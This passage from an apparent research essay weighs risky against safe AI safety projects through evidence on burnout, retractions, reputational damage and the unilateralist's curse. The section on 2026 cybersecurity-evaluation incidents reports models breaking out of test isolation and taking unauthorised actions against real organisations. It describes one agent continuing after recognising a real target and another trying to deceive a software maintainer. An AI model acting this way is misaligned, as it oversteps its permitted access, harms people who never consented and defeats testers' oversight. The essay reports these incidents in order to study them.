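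### When the project itself fails

Astronomy offers a cleaner test of project failure, because clouds can ruin anyone's telescope session. Hill (2019), in *Searching for Superstars*, compared astronomers who had good weather with those who had bad weather. Good weather gave novices more publications, citations and later telescope time, but the advantage faded after about four years. Weather had no detectable effect on whether novices stayed in academia, and it didn't change veterans' productivity. But a failed alignment idea is harder to attribute to bad luck than a cloudy night, so the researcher and her next employer are more likely to wonder whether she was at fault.

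Failure may also do more damage when it leaves a gap in the publication record. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (2023) examined computer scientists who began their careers between 1970 and 2000. The number of papers they wrote in their first three years was the strongest predictor of who dropped out, but citations to those papers didn't predict it. This is partly circular, because the study defined dropping out as publishing nothing for ten years. The finding still fits the earlier point that committees can see publications but not effort. It is also a reason to prefer ambitious projects that yield something publishable even if the main idea fails.

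### Failing again and again

Someone who takes only long shots will probably fail several times in a row. Yin, Wang and colleagues studied repeated failure in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), using 776,721 NIH grant applications from 139,091 scientists, along with records of startup founders and terrorist organisations. They compared those who succeeded after a run of failures with those who failed and then didn't try again for at least five years.

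The two groups started out equally good and failed about the same number of times. They began to diverge by the second failure. The eventual successes came back faster after each attempt, and their second attempts were better than their first, while the others showed no clear improvement. (For the NIH applicants, the evidence of improvement on the second attempt is weak, with a p-value of 0.09.)

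Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many parts, such as the budget and preliminary data of a grant proposal. For each part, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best one from her last k attempts. She makes a new version with probability

p = (1 − x)^α

where x is the quality of her best recent version, from 0 to 1, and α measures how readily she settles for a good one. If k is below 1/α, she keeps losing good versions and soon stops improving. If k is above it, each failure leaves her with better material. With α at 0.4, for instance, the threshold is 2.5, so someone who draws on her last two attempts stagnates and someone who draws on her last three keeps getting better. People who stagnate in this model aren't lazy. They spend extra effort redoing parts that were already good.

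In the running example, the long shot has the same 10% chance every time, as if nothing carried over from one attempt to the next. That may be right for a researcher who drops each failed idea for an unrelated one. If a researcher's long shots share tools, data or theory, her chances could improve, and she can check whether her second attempt went faster and got further than her first. Her progress will be harder to judge than a grant applicant's, because nobody scores failed approaches to alignment the way the NIH scores every proposal.

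Yin and colleagues' data suggest that the chance of quitting fell as consecutive failures mounted. Very long runs of failure were more common than they would have been if people had the same chance of stopping after each one. This is probably because easily discouraged people had already left, so the pattern offers little reassurance to a researcher who doesn't yet know whether she is easily discouraged.

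Suppose a researcher's chance of quitting rises with consecutive failures, from 10% after one to 20% after two, 30% after three and so on, and falls back after a success. Eight long shots then yield 8.4 units on average, and eight safe projects yield 6.9. If the chance starts at 15% and rises by 15 points each time, the two policies yield about the same. So if it started at 12.6%, as in the near-miss study, and each further failure added another 12.6 points, long shots would lose most of their lead. No study of research careers has measured whether further failures add that much.

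### Burnout has many other causes

Many researchers report distress. *Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students in Medicine and Health Sciences*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which 53% of medical PhD students had moderate or high burnout. Estimates ranged from 21% to 28% for depression and from 9% to 38% for anxiety, partly because the studies used different questionnaires. Conditions also vary between countries. *Mental health in academia*, a survey of 1,380 Indonesian academics, found that 63% had little or no anxiety, although those under more pressure to publish reported somewhat more distress.

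Noe, Wild and colleagues (2026), in *Relative importance of psychosocial and organizational predictors of burnout among European researchers*, tried to separate the causes of burnout using a survey of 4,026 people. The factors they measured explained about half of the differences in burnout. The table divides that half among the factors.

| Factor | Junior researchers | Senior researchers |
|---|---|---|
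| Resilience (feeling able to recover from stress) | 25% | 23% |
| Knowing what the job requires | 15% | 14% |
| Conflict between work and family | 9% | 12% |
| Work-related stress | 8% | 11% |
| Job security | 8% | 8% |
| Tasks that seem unnecessary or unreasonable | 6% | 9% |
| How much the supervisor cares | 5% | not asked |
| Supervisor's pressure for results | 4% | not asked |

(The remaining factors, which include job control and a sense of community, account for the rest.)

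The table doesn't list failure because the survey had no question about it. Failure may still contribute to several items in the table, since a failed project can threaten someone's job and provoke a demanding supervisor. But vague expectations, family conflict and pointless chores trouble people whose projects succeed too. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show what caused what, and burnout may lower people's confidence that they can recover from stress. Noe and colleagues caution that resilience and burnout overlap considerably, and that the findings don't mean researchers should simply toughen up.

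### What is known about AI safety

There is little direct evidence from AI safety. In *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, Julian Hazell (2026) draws on a survey in which 59% reported burnout, 52% said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), the respondents were about 80 self-selected people, some of whom worked on animal welfare or other causes. The 45% also can't be used as an estimate of q, because it covers every source of strain and includes people who had only considered cutting back or leaving.

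Hazell asked an AI model to estimate the total loss of output from mental health problems in the field. It gave 6–7%, with a range of about 3% to 13%, and he suspects the true figure is higher. The estimate is rough, but even the top of the range is far below the roughly 30% permanent loss *per failure* that would change the choice of project.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is a first-hand account of a summer at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports a fair amount of burnout, including one resident who burned out quickly and went back to a more conventional path. The explanations it gives are high moral stakes, poor management and a social life in which people discuss AI at lunch, at home and at parties. It doesn't describe anyone burning out because an ambitious project failed.

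Replying to Hazell, one commenter said that early-career academics report similar problems, and suspected that people find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work. Another argued that AI safety is better funded and more secure than academia, so the similar figures suggest that the subject itself adds to the distress. A third doubted that the field is more secure, since it runs largely on short fellowships, each followed by another application. The same commenter cited a figure from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. If alumni had typically been through two failed projects, with a 30% chance of leaving after each, only about half would remain. But many are recent graduates who may not have had a project fail yet, and some of those still in the field are moving between temporary posts.

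A larger survey, Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026), could help. It is open to anyone involved with effective altruism, and its organisers have promised to publish results this year. For now, the claim that failed long-shot projects drive people out of AI safety is based on anecdote and analogy.

### Thriving, sharing and making excuses

An average effect can hide large differences between people, and some enjoy working on problems they will probably fail to solve. A researcher's reaction to her last serious failure is probably a better guide than any survey to how she will handle more of them, especially if she is early in her career.

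She may also be able to reduce the damage without giving up the long shot. One of the people 80,000 Hours interviewed said that unusual careers are lonely, because friends don't understand them and the community gives them little status. Colleagues can help with this and share the risk. Suppose five researchers divide their time equally among five independent long shots. Each still contributes 2 units per round on average, but the chance that a round produces no success falls from 90% for a researcher working alone to 59% for the group (0.9⁵). Safe projects would be the better policy only if the group broke up after more than about 42% of its fruitless rounds. Sharing doesn't help if all five ideas depend on the same mistaken assumption.

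Rethink Wellbeing also runs peer support groups, and its operations lead says earlier ones may have added four to eight productive hours a week. That is the organisation's estimate of its own programme, but even if the benefit were much smaller, joining a group would sacrifice less than choosing the safe project, which yields 1.1 fewer units on average than the long shot each time she chooses it.

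The risk of burnout can also become an excuse for ordinary caution, because nobody else can check how close a researcher is to quitting, and she may not know herself. She can test her motives by imagining that this is her last project before she retires. Burnout matters to the world only because it reduces later work, so it gives an altruist no reason to choose a safe last project. If she would still choose the safe one, she is probably worried about her record or wants to be sure of having achieved something.

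### Safe work can be demoralising too

A researcher who thinks her dependable project won't make any difference may lose heart even if it keeps succeeding. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally didn't believe current research was on track to solve alignment. The survey doesn't show whether that belief makes them unhappy, and some people may find it motivating. In Noe and colleagues' data, people with more tasks they considered unnecessary or unreasonable were more burned out, but those tasks were mostly things like administration, not modest research.

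If safe work she doesn't believe in wears her down, even a small effect matters a lot, because she faces it on every safe project, including the ones that succeed. If each safe project has a 10% chance of making her leave out of disillusionment, the long shots are better unless each failure has at least about a 50% chance of making her quit, compared with 32% without this effect.

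## Can failed ambitious projects damage the field's reputation?

A failed project can reduce a researcher's later work through burnout and disillusionment, and it can also reduce what other people get done if outsiders judge the whole field by it. Funders, officials and students who might join can't read every paper, so they go by the few projects they have heard of. In a field of about a thousand people, one well-known failure could make it harder for the others to win grants, recruit people or get a hearing from government.

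The researcher who picks a project bears very little of the damage its failure does to the field's reputation. An altruist has to count all the harm to her colleagues, which a careerist can ignore, so the altruist has more reason to be cautious here, the reverse of most of the earlier comparisons.

### How much would a failure have to cost?

Suppose every failed project, of either kind, costs the rest of the field c units of progress. The long shot fails 90% of the time and the safe project 10%, so on average they are worth:

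- Long shot: 2 − 0.9c
- Safe project: 0.9 − 0.1c

The two projects are equal when 2 − 0.9c = 0.9 − 0.1c, or 1.1 = 0.8c, so c = 1.375. The safe project is the better choice only if each failure does more than about 1.4 units of harm to other people, which is more than the benefit of a safe project that works.

That figure is an average over all failures, and most failures never reach anyone outside the field. If outsiders hear about one in 20, and the other 19 do no damage, that one must do 27.5 units of damage to produce the average. This is more than a successful long shot produces, but it isn't an absurd loss for the whole field. A thousand researchers on safe projects together produce about 900 units, so the loss is about 3% of one round of work.

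Very rare disasters could also make the safe project the better choice. If a notorious failure wiped out a full round of the field's work, it would take only about one notorious failure in every 650 failures. So ordinary failures matter less than how often failures become scandals and what causes that.

### The neighbours of a retracted paper

The best measurements come from retractions, in which a journal or the authors withdraw a published paper. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues studied 1,104 of them in biomedicine in *Retractions* (2014). For each one, they used keywords to find earlier papers on the same topic by other people. They compared these papers, about 60,000 in all, with about 110,000 others that appeared next to them in the same journals.

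After a retraction, related papers received about 6% fewer citations a year than comparison papers, and the gap kept widening over the following ten years. The gap was 14% in "hot" fields, where many of the papers were recent, and 3% elsewhere. This is a bad sign for a field growing as fast as AI safety. Retractions that left the findings intact, such as those for plagiarism or a publisher's error, did not measurably reduce citations to related papers.

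Where the retracted results were invalid, the number of new papers in the field also dropped by about 27% relative to comparison fields, and NIH funding dropped by about 74%. These fields are very narrow, with four or five papers a year, so 27% is roughly one paper a year. The funding figure counts only grants that went on to produce a paper in the field, so it partly double-counts the drop in papers. Still, if a unit of progress is roughly an ordinary paper, a failure as damaging as a retraction would reduce the field's progress by more than 1.4 units within about two years.

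One reason not to apply that number directly to failed long shots is that Azoulay and colleagues can't tell where the missing citations went. A biologist who leaves a tainted topic usually keeps doing biology, and an alignment researcher who drops interpretability for monitoring is still working on safety. An altruist should count as a loss only the work that leaves the field or moves to something less useful.

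A retraction withdraws a claim, but most failed long shots never produce a claim that anyone has to withdraw, because the idea doesn't work. The nearest published equivalent is a finding that other scientists can't reproduce, and *Self-correction in science* notes that failed replications seem to reduce a paper's citations far less than retraction does, if at all.

### Honest mistakes and misconduct

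Most failed long shots are honest, so it matters a lot whether honest failures hurt neighbouring work. In the retraction study, they didn't appear to. Among retractions of invalid results, the neighbours of deliberately deceptive papers lost 7.8% of their citations, while the neighbours of honest mistakes lost none on average. But the margin of error on the second estimate runs from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 10%, so honest mistakes could still do about as much damage as the average retraction.

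Azoulay and colleagues think scientists avoid a field after a retraction partly because they fear for their own reputations. Company scientists, who presumably care more about whether an idea leads to a product, cited related papers almost as much as before, while academics cited them about 5% less. Some of this avoidance is probably also sensible, since a retraction can reveal that a topic was less promising than people thought.

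Fear of being associated with discredited work can lead researchers to abandon good ideas along with bad ones. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed in a paper to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but the paper turned out to be fraudulent. South Korea then restricted its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some researchers left the area. A Harvard group showed only in late 2007 that some of the Korean team's lesser claims contained useful insights.

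An honest mistake does damage the reputation of the person responsible. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) followed 376 American medical school faculty who had a paper retracted and 759 who hadn't. It looked only at earlier papers outside the retracted paper's subfield, to separate a loss of trust in the person from a loss of trust in the topic. After a retraction, those papers lost 10.7% of their citations overall, 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after honest mistakes. Eminent scientists lost the most, nearly 20%, but only when misconduct was involved.

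Reporting one's own errors seems to limit the damage. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined 667 retractions across all the sciences, each the only one in its authors' careers. When someone else had exposed the problem, the authors' earlier papers lost 6.9% of their citations a year. When the authors had reported the error themselves, there was no significant loss. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, so the study doesn't show that confessing would have protected the others' citations.

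When a bold project fails, its junior staff may also suffer more than the well-known researcher who led it. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study of co-authors, which found that the most eminent 10% hardly suffered after a shared retraction, while their less eminent colleagues did. This study compares people on the same paper, whereas the scandal study compares people on different papers, so both results can be right.

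### Gene therapy after 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood, which he controlled with diet and medication. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died four days after doctors gave him an experimental virus designed to carry the treatment.

Jesse Gelsinger's death first affected the colleagues of the researchers who ran his trial. As Halim reports in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000, and the university eventually closed the programme. The damage seems to have spread beyond the institute. *Gene therapies development* attributes drops in the number of new trials to published reports of adverse events, and it shows a sharp rise only between 2012 and 2015,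 around the time Europe approved its first gene therapy. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* states the popular view in its title, and Biopolitical Times' *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death?* (2019) notes that many accounts repeat it.

Nobody can say how much of that decade was due to Gelsinger's death. Children in an early trial in France later developed leukaemia as a side effect, which would have slowed the field by itself, and the treatments may have needed another ten years anyway. *Small populations, big impact* argues that reactions to press coverage of such events can be disproportionate and delay progress, but it also credits Gelsinger's case with making later trials safer. One person interviewed in WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* thinks the extra oversight went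 too far, making trials more expensive and research too averse to risk.

The case also differs from an honest failure. The lead investigator, James Wilson, owned stock in the company developing the therapy. The FDA charged him with several violations, and in 2005 he accepted five years of restrictions on his human research. The magazine Distillations reports that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these cases (under 6%) promptly, as the rules required. So when outsiders looked into one death, they found that the field hadn't been telling them about its failures, which gave them good reason to trust it less.

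The gene therapy case is therefore better evidence that rare disasters can damage a field's reputation than that failed long shots can. A patient's death is a different kind of failure from an idea that didn't work out, and much of the scandal came from conflicts of interest and missing reports, which can also occur in conventional projects.

### Effective altruism after FTX

The collapse of FTX looks similar, since it too involved misconduct. It also cost AI safety money directly, because FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed $160 million to effective altruist causes and put AI at the top of its list. AI safety would have lost this donor even if effective altruism's reputation had not suffered.

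Reputational damage is harder to measure, but a Freethought Blogs post, *Risk neutrality in EA*, shows how it can happen. The post calls it a bit unfair to hold effective altruists directly responsible for Bankman-Fried's fraud. But it still uses his views to introduce theirs, and concludes that their generalisations about risk neutrality are dubious and potentially harmful. Some of the criticism concerns the argument rather than Bankman-Fried. For instance, the post asks whether research funding doesn't usually have diminishing returns, which is a fair question whatever happened at FTX.

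The damage then spread to AI research, which had nothing to do with the exchange. One reader, who said they didn't think about charity much, wondered whether rich people could claim tax breaks by giving to bogus charities, and offered AI research as an example. The reader seemed to think its aim was to upload human minds to computers while avoiding a robot uprising. A single blog post and its comments can't show what the public thought, and that reader might have dismissed AI safety anyway. But this is the kind of reaction the argument predicts when someone first encounters the field through its most notorious supporter.

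### What did the field promise?

The scandal study includes a simple model of why some failures hurt a reputation more than others. Observers start with some belief that a scientist is reliable and revise it when something goes wrong. How much they revise it depends on how much more often things go wrong for unreliable scientists than for reliable ones. If both fail about equally often, a failure barely changes the belief.

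The same reasoning works for a field. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that AI safety is a serious field, and that an unserious one would never succeed at anything. If a serious field succeeds with probability p, then after one failure the outsider's belief should fall from 50% to

(1 − p) / (1 − p + 1)

The outsider usually has to take p from the researchers themselves. The table shows how the belief falls when every project fails.

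| Chance of success the field claimed | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | Almost 0% |

A common reply to the worry about reputation is that overclaiming does the damage and failure does very little. The reply rests on figures in which a failed long shot lowers trust in the field by 3 points if the researcher had described it as a long shot, and by 41 points if she had described it as a near certainty.

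Surveys suggest people react roughly this way. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary scientist who had published an interesting result. When she failed to reproduce it and published the failure, ratings of her ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and of her ethics by 0.44. When she dismissed the failed replication, both fell by about 0.3. The lowest ratings went to a scientist who never checked her result and moved on to something else. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers answered similarly, though they judged moving on less harshly.

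These were short descriptions of an invented person, with no money at stake and no rival camp to exploit the admission. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that real disputes are messier. The scandal study also gives reason to doubt that real audiences are so careful. Misconduct made up about the same share of retractions among eminent scientists as among others, so it shouldn't have hurt eminent scientists more, but it did. One explanation is that famous cases get more publicity.

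In AI safety, complaints about overclaiming have mostly come from within the field. The LessWrong commenter who thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field also wished that its researchers had been much more careful in describing their progress towards ambitious goals. The commenter was mainly concerned about the quality of the research, not what outsiders would think of it. But a funder who had believed the stronger claims would be in the bottom row of the table.

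Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to what the survey respondents reward when it said openly that it was changing course. The critic who objected follows the field closely, so that dispute doesn't show how outsiders saw the announcement.

The reply about overclaiming is right but incomplete, because long shots encourage overclaiming. A researcher with a 10% chance of success needs funding, which gives her a motive to claim better odds. A risk-neutral funder should back the long shot at any chance above 4.5%, but a cautious one might want 50%, and few people could contradict an inflated estimate because ambitious proposals are so hard to judge. If honest odds don't attract money, the long shots that go ahead will tend to be the ones whose researchers exaggerated. A researcher proposing the safe project has less reason to exaggerate, since its odds are already 90%.

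She can avoid most of this by writing down her estimate at the start and publishing the result whatever it is. She may lose a grant by doing so, which is bad for her, and for the world if the project was worth doing. Repeated failures also hurt a field's reputation even when it reports them honestly. After ten straight failures of projects given a 10% chance of success, the outsider's belief in the field falls to 26%, so a field can't pursue only long shots indefinitely, however honest it is about them.

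### Looking trivial

Caution can hurt a scientist's reputation too. Ebersole and colleagues also asked people to compare a scientist whose results were "boring but certain" with one whose results were "exciting but uncertain". The public considered the boring one smarter, more ethical and a better scientist, but thought the exciting one more creative and more likely to be celebrated. The psychology researchers also rated the boring scientist higher on ethics and quality, but by wide margins they expected the exciting one to get and keep a job.

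If that is how academic hiring works, a field that produces only small, dependable results may be trusted and still fail to attract talented people. Outsiders might also conclude that a group warning of catastrophe while improving benchmarks by a few points doesn't believe its own warnings. Suppose, in the earlier equation, that each safe success does 0.2 units of damage by making the field look slightly trivial. The safe project is then worth 0.18 less on average, and each failure has to do 1.6 units of damage instead of 1.4 before the safe project is the better choice.

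In the model of outsiders' beliefs, though, the safe project has one advantage. Suppose the field is serious and states its odds honestly. After one long shot, an outsider's belief that the field is serious averages 53%, because nine times in ten the outsider sees only a failure. After one safe project, it averages 91%. A field that nobody has heard of can therefore establish itself much faster with dependable work.

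But a few successes are enough to earn outsiders' trust. In the model, the first success shows that the field is serious, because an unserious field never succeeds. Real outsiders would probably need a handful. Once a field has some reliable results, the next safe project adds very little to its standing, so a researcher considering that project can ignore its effect on trust.

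## What if a bold safety project could do harm?

The failed projects discussed so far wasted time, ended careers or embarrassed colleagues, but the research itself never left anyone less safe. Some research can make people less safe, and a risk-neutral researcher has to count that harm too. To her, a loss of 30 units matters as much as a gain of 30.

Suppose the long shot still has a 10% chance of producing 20 units, but now also has a 5% chance of making things worse by 30 units. Its expected value becomes

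0.1 × 20 + 0.05 × (−30) + 0.85 × 0 = 0.5 units

The safe project, at 0.9, is now better, and she should choose it even if she doesn't mind risk at all.

A project's *negative tail* is the set of unlikely outcomes in which it leaves the world worse off. The long shot has a higher expected value than the safe project only if the chance of harm times its size is below 1.1 units. If the possible loss is 30 units, the chance has to be below 3.7%. If the loss is 1,000 units, which is slightly more than a thousand safe projects produce, the chance has to be below 0.11%. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance for an untried idea, and that is a good reason to follow 80,000 Hours' advice and rule out such projects first. Comparing only the best 10% of outcomes would miss the 30-unit loss.

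The safe project could do harm too, and the choice between the two depends only on the difference in their expected value. If both had a 5% chance of losing 30 units, the long shot would again be ahead by 1.1 units, although the safe project would be worth less than doing nothing.

*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a critique of AE Studio's research plans, argues that people comparing safety ideas should ask how sure they are that success would help at all. It quotes placeholder values from a Rethink Priorities model of a large AI safety project, which has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If the project does have an effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is harmful, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit would have been. On those numbers, harm cancels only about 13% of the expected benefit, compared with 75% in the running example. The critique doesn't put much weight on the exact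 figures, but notes that nearly all the model's risk-averse weightings made the project look worse than doing nothing.

### Speeding up the technology

Work that makes AI systems easier to direct also makes them more useful, and companies invest more in products that people want. If dangerous AI arrives sooner as a result, everyone working on safety has less time.

The best-known dispute over whether a safety project did harm concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano stands behind his work on it between 2017 and 2020, though he doesn't think such research is automatically good. He argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' earnings, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. One reader was baffled, because ChatGPT had just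 succeeded and the reader thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment.

Another commenter in the same thread put that at 2% to 5% of total investment in AI, and guessed that it would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. If a thousand safety researchers produce about 900 units a year, they lose about 17 units for each week of lost time, so a loss of 30 units is about 12 days of their work. Many people contributed to ChatGPT, so any one researcher's share of the loss was presumably much smaller. Still, a loss of 30 units isn't an absurd figure for a project that makes AI much more useful.

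A common defence of potentially harmful work is that somebody else would soon have done it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this a dangerous argument and uses Christiano's post as an example. Conjecture thinks the downsides of advancing capabilities are much larger than they look, and that a merely plausible case for doing so isn't enough.

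The defence that someone else would have done the project anyway is sometimes true, but a researcher who uses it to discount the harm must also discount the benefit. If there is an even chance that someone else would have done the long shot just as soon, her expected harm falls from 1.5 units to 0.75, and her expected benefit falls from 2 to 1.

### Findings that others can misuse

A technique that gives precise control over a model's behaviour works for whoever controls the model. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may therefore make catastrophic misuse more likely. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that such techniques could be used for censorship.

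Neither paper calls for an end to alignment research. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* points to the harm that poorly aligned models already do, including reported suicides, and to the higher stakes as AI acts with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without fine-grained control of AI behaviour. It also recommends that technical alignment papers briefly assess how people could misuse the method.

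This sort of harm comes from success, because a method that doesn't work is of little use to a censor. In the running example, by contrast, the −30 was a separate outcome from the 20-unit breakthrough. If a successful long shot brings 20 units of progress but also enables misuse that does c units of harm, its expected value is 0.1 × (20 − c), which is lower than the safe project's when c is above 11. A researcher whose idea could give someone much tighter control over AI should therefore ask who would use it if it worked perfectly.

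### False reassurance

Safety research can also do harm by persuading people that a system is safer than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ability tests, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which rates conversations by how much people would like them, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Ordinary ability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model, score higher on these "alignment" benchmarks and announce progress on safety without having made any.

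*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would use this measure to decide funding, paying only for projects whose correlation with capabilities is below a threshold. The rule could catch capability work relabelled as safety. It is less suited to catching work that speeds up AI progress, because a high correlation shows that more capable models score better on a benchmark, not that the research made them more capable. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have a low correlation, so a funder would struggle to apply the rule to a proposal.

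*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why good scores are weak evidence of safety. Unlike most AI research, which has to show what a system can do, safety research has to show that nobody can make the system do something harmful. If a system passes 99.9% of test cases, the 0.1% it failed are more informative than the score.

This danger applies at least as much to the safe project. If it produces a better test for deceptive behaviour, a developer might release a dangerous model because it passed. If one in 30 tests that seemed to work misled someone in this way, and did 30 units of harm each time, the safe project would be worth about nothing on average.

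### Tests that reached real systems

Researchers test models for dangerous abilities before companies release them, and in 2026 several of those tests affected outsiders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left them connected. They mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. One kept going after recognising that its target was real, while the most recent model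 stopped.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused to cooperate. AISI found no resulting harm, but said several cases came close to causing it.

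AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they could have solved the task as intended. A later review, described in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on.

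Testing models for dangerous abilities is routine, dependable work that a cautious researcher might choose. The danger in these cases came from how the testers contained the models, and they could reduce it without giving up the tests. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), Anthropic has restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its controls work.

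If precautions like these cut the long shot's chance of losing 30 units from 5% to 1%, they raise its expected value from 0.5 to 1.7 units. She should be willing to give up as much as 1.2 units of progress for them, which is more than the safe project produces.

People also learned from the incidents. AISI says it exists to uncover such behaviour, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treats the incidents as evidence of a wider problem with controlling AI agents. A risk-neutral researcher would count that knowledge as a benefit. But the people the agents targeted never agreed to take part, and an expected-value calculation doesn't show who bears the losses.

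### The unilateralist's curse

A group of researchers can do too many harmful things even if each of them weighs the benefits and harms honestly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers an action that affects everyone and that any one of several people can take alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person wants only the common good and acts if she thinks the action would do more good than harm. Because their estimates contain random errors, the most optimistic person may go ahead even if most of the others correctly see that the action is harmful.

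If V is the action's true value, N is the number of people and F(x) is the chance that a person's error is below x, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each person acts only if she overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. She holds back the other 84% of the time, so all five hold back 42% of the time (0.84⁵) and at least one acts 58% of the time.

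| People able to act | True value −2 | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 37% | 97% | Over 99% |

(Each entry is the chance that someone acts.)

In the model, the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, even though nobody is selfish and nobody is optimistic on average. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overvalued the item most. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, saying they could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

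A risk-neutral altruist who trusts her own estimate behaves like the people in the model. She can avoid the curse and stay risk-neutral by adjusting her estimate to account for what others' inaction suggests about the project.

### Deliberating, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which someone in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this, and the example of the five people shows how well each works.

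| How the five decide | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only if her estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One of them decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone has to agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Deliberation, in which people share their evidence and reasoning, works best if it leads them to one pooled estimate. But the people may not know of one another or may still disagree after talking, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous.

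A person who can't consult anyone can set a higher threshold for acting. She estimates the action's value assuming that she is the most optimistic person who could take it, as a sensible bidder estimates an item's value assuming that everyone else has bid less. For actions whose true values are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. They doubt that many people could do this calculation in real life.

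The remaining option is to defer to the group, which they describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher can keep believing that everyone else is wrong and still follow existing rules, a majority vote or her best guess at how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, although that person could still be wrong. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

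The choice of voters affects the result. If only people capable of an action can vote on it, the vote leaves out those who thought the action was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. Bostrom and colleagues mention including everyone the action would affect, but leave open who should vote.

Giving every person a veto creates the opposite danger. In the last row of the table, a good action goes ahead less than half the time, because the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides. A review panel that requires unanimous approval would block many useful projects.

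### Has acting alone mostly been good?

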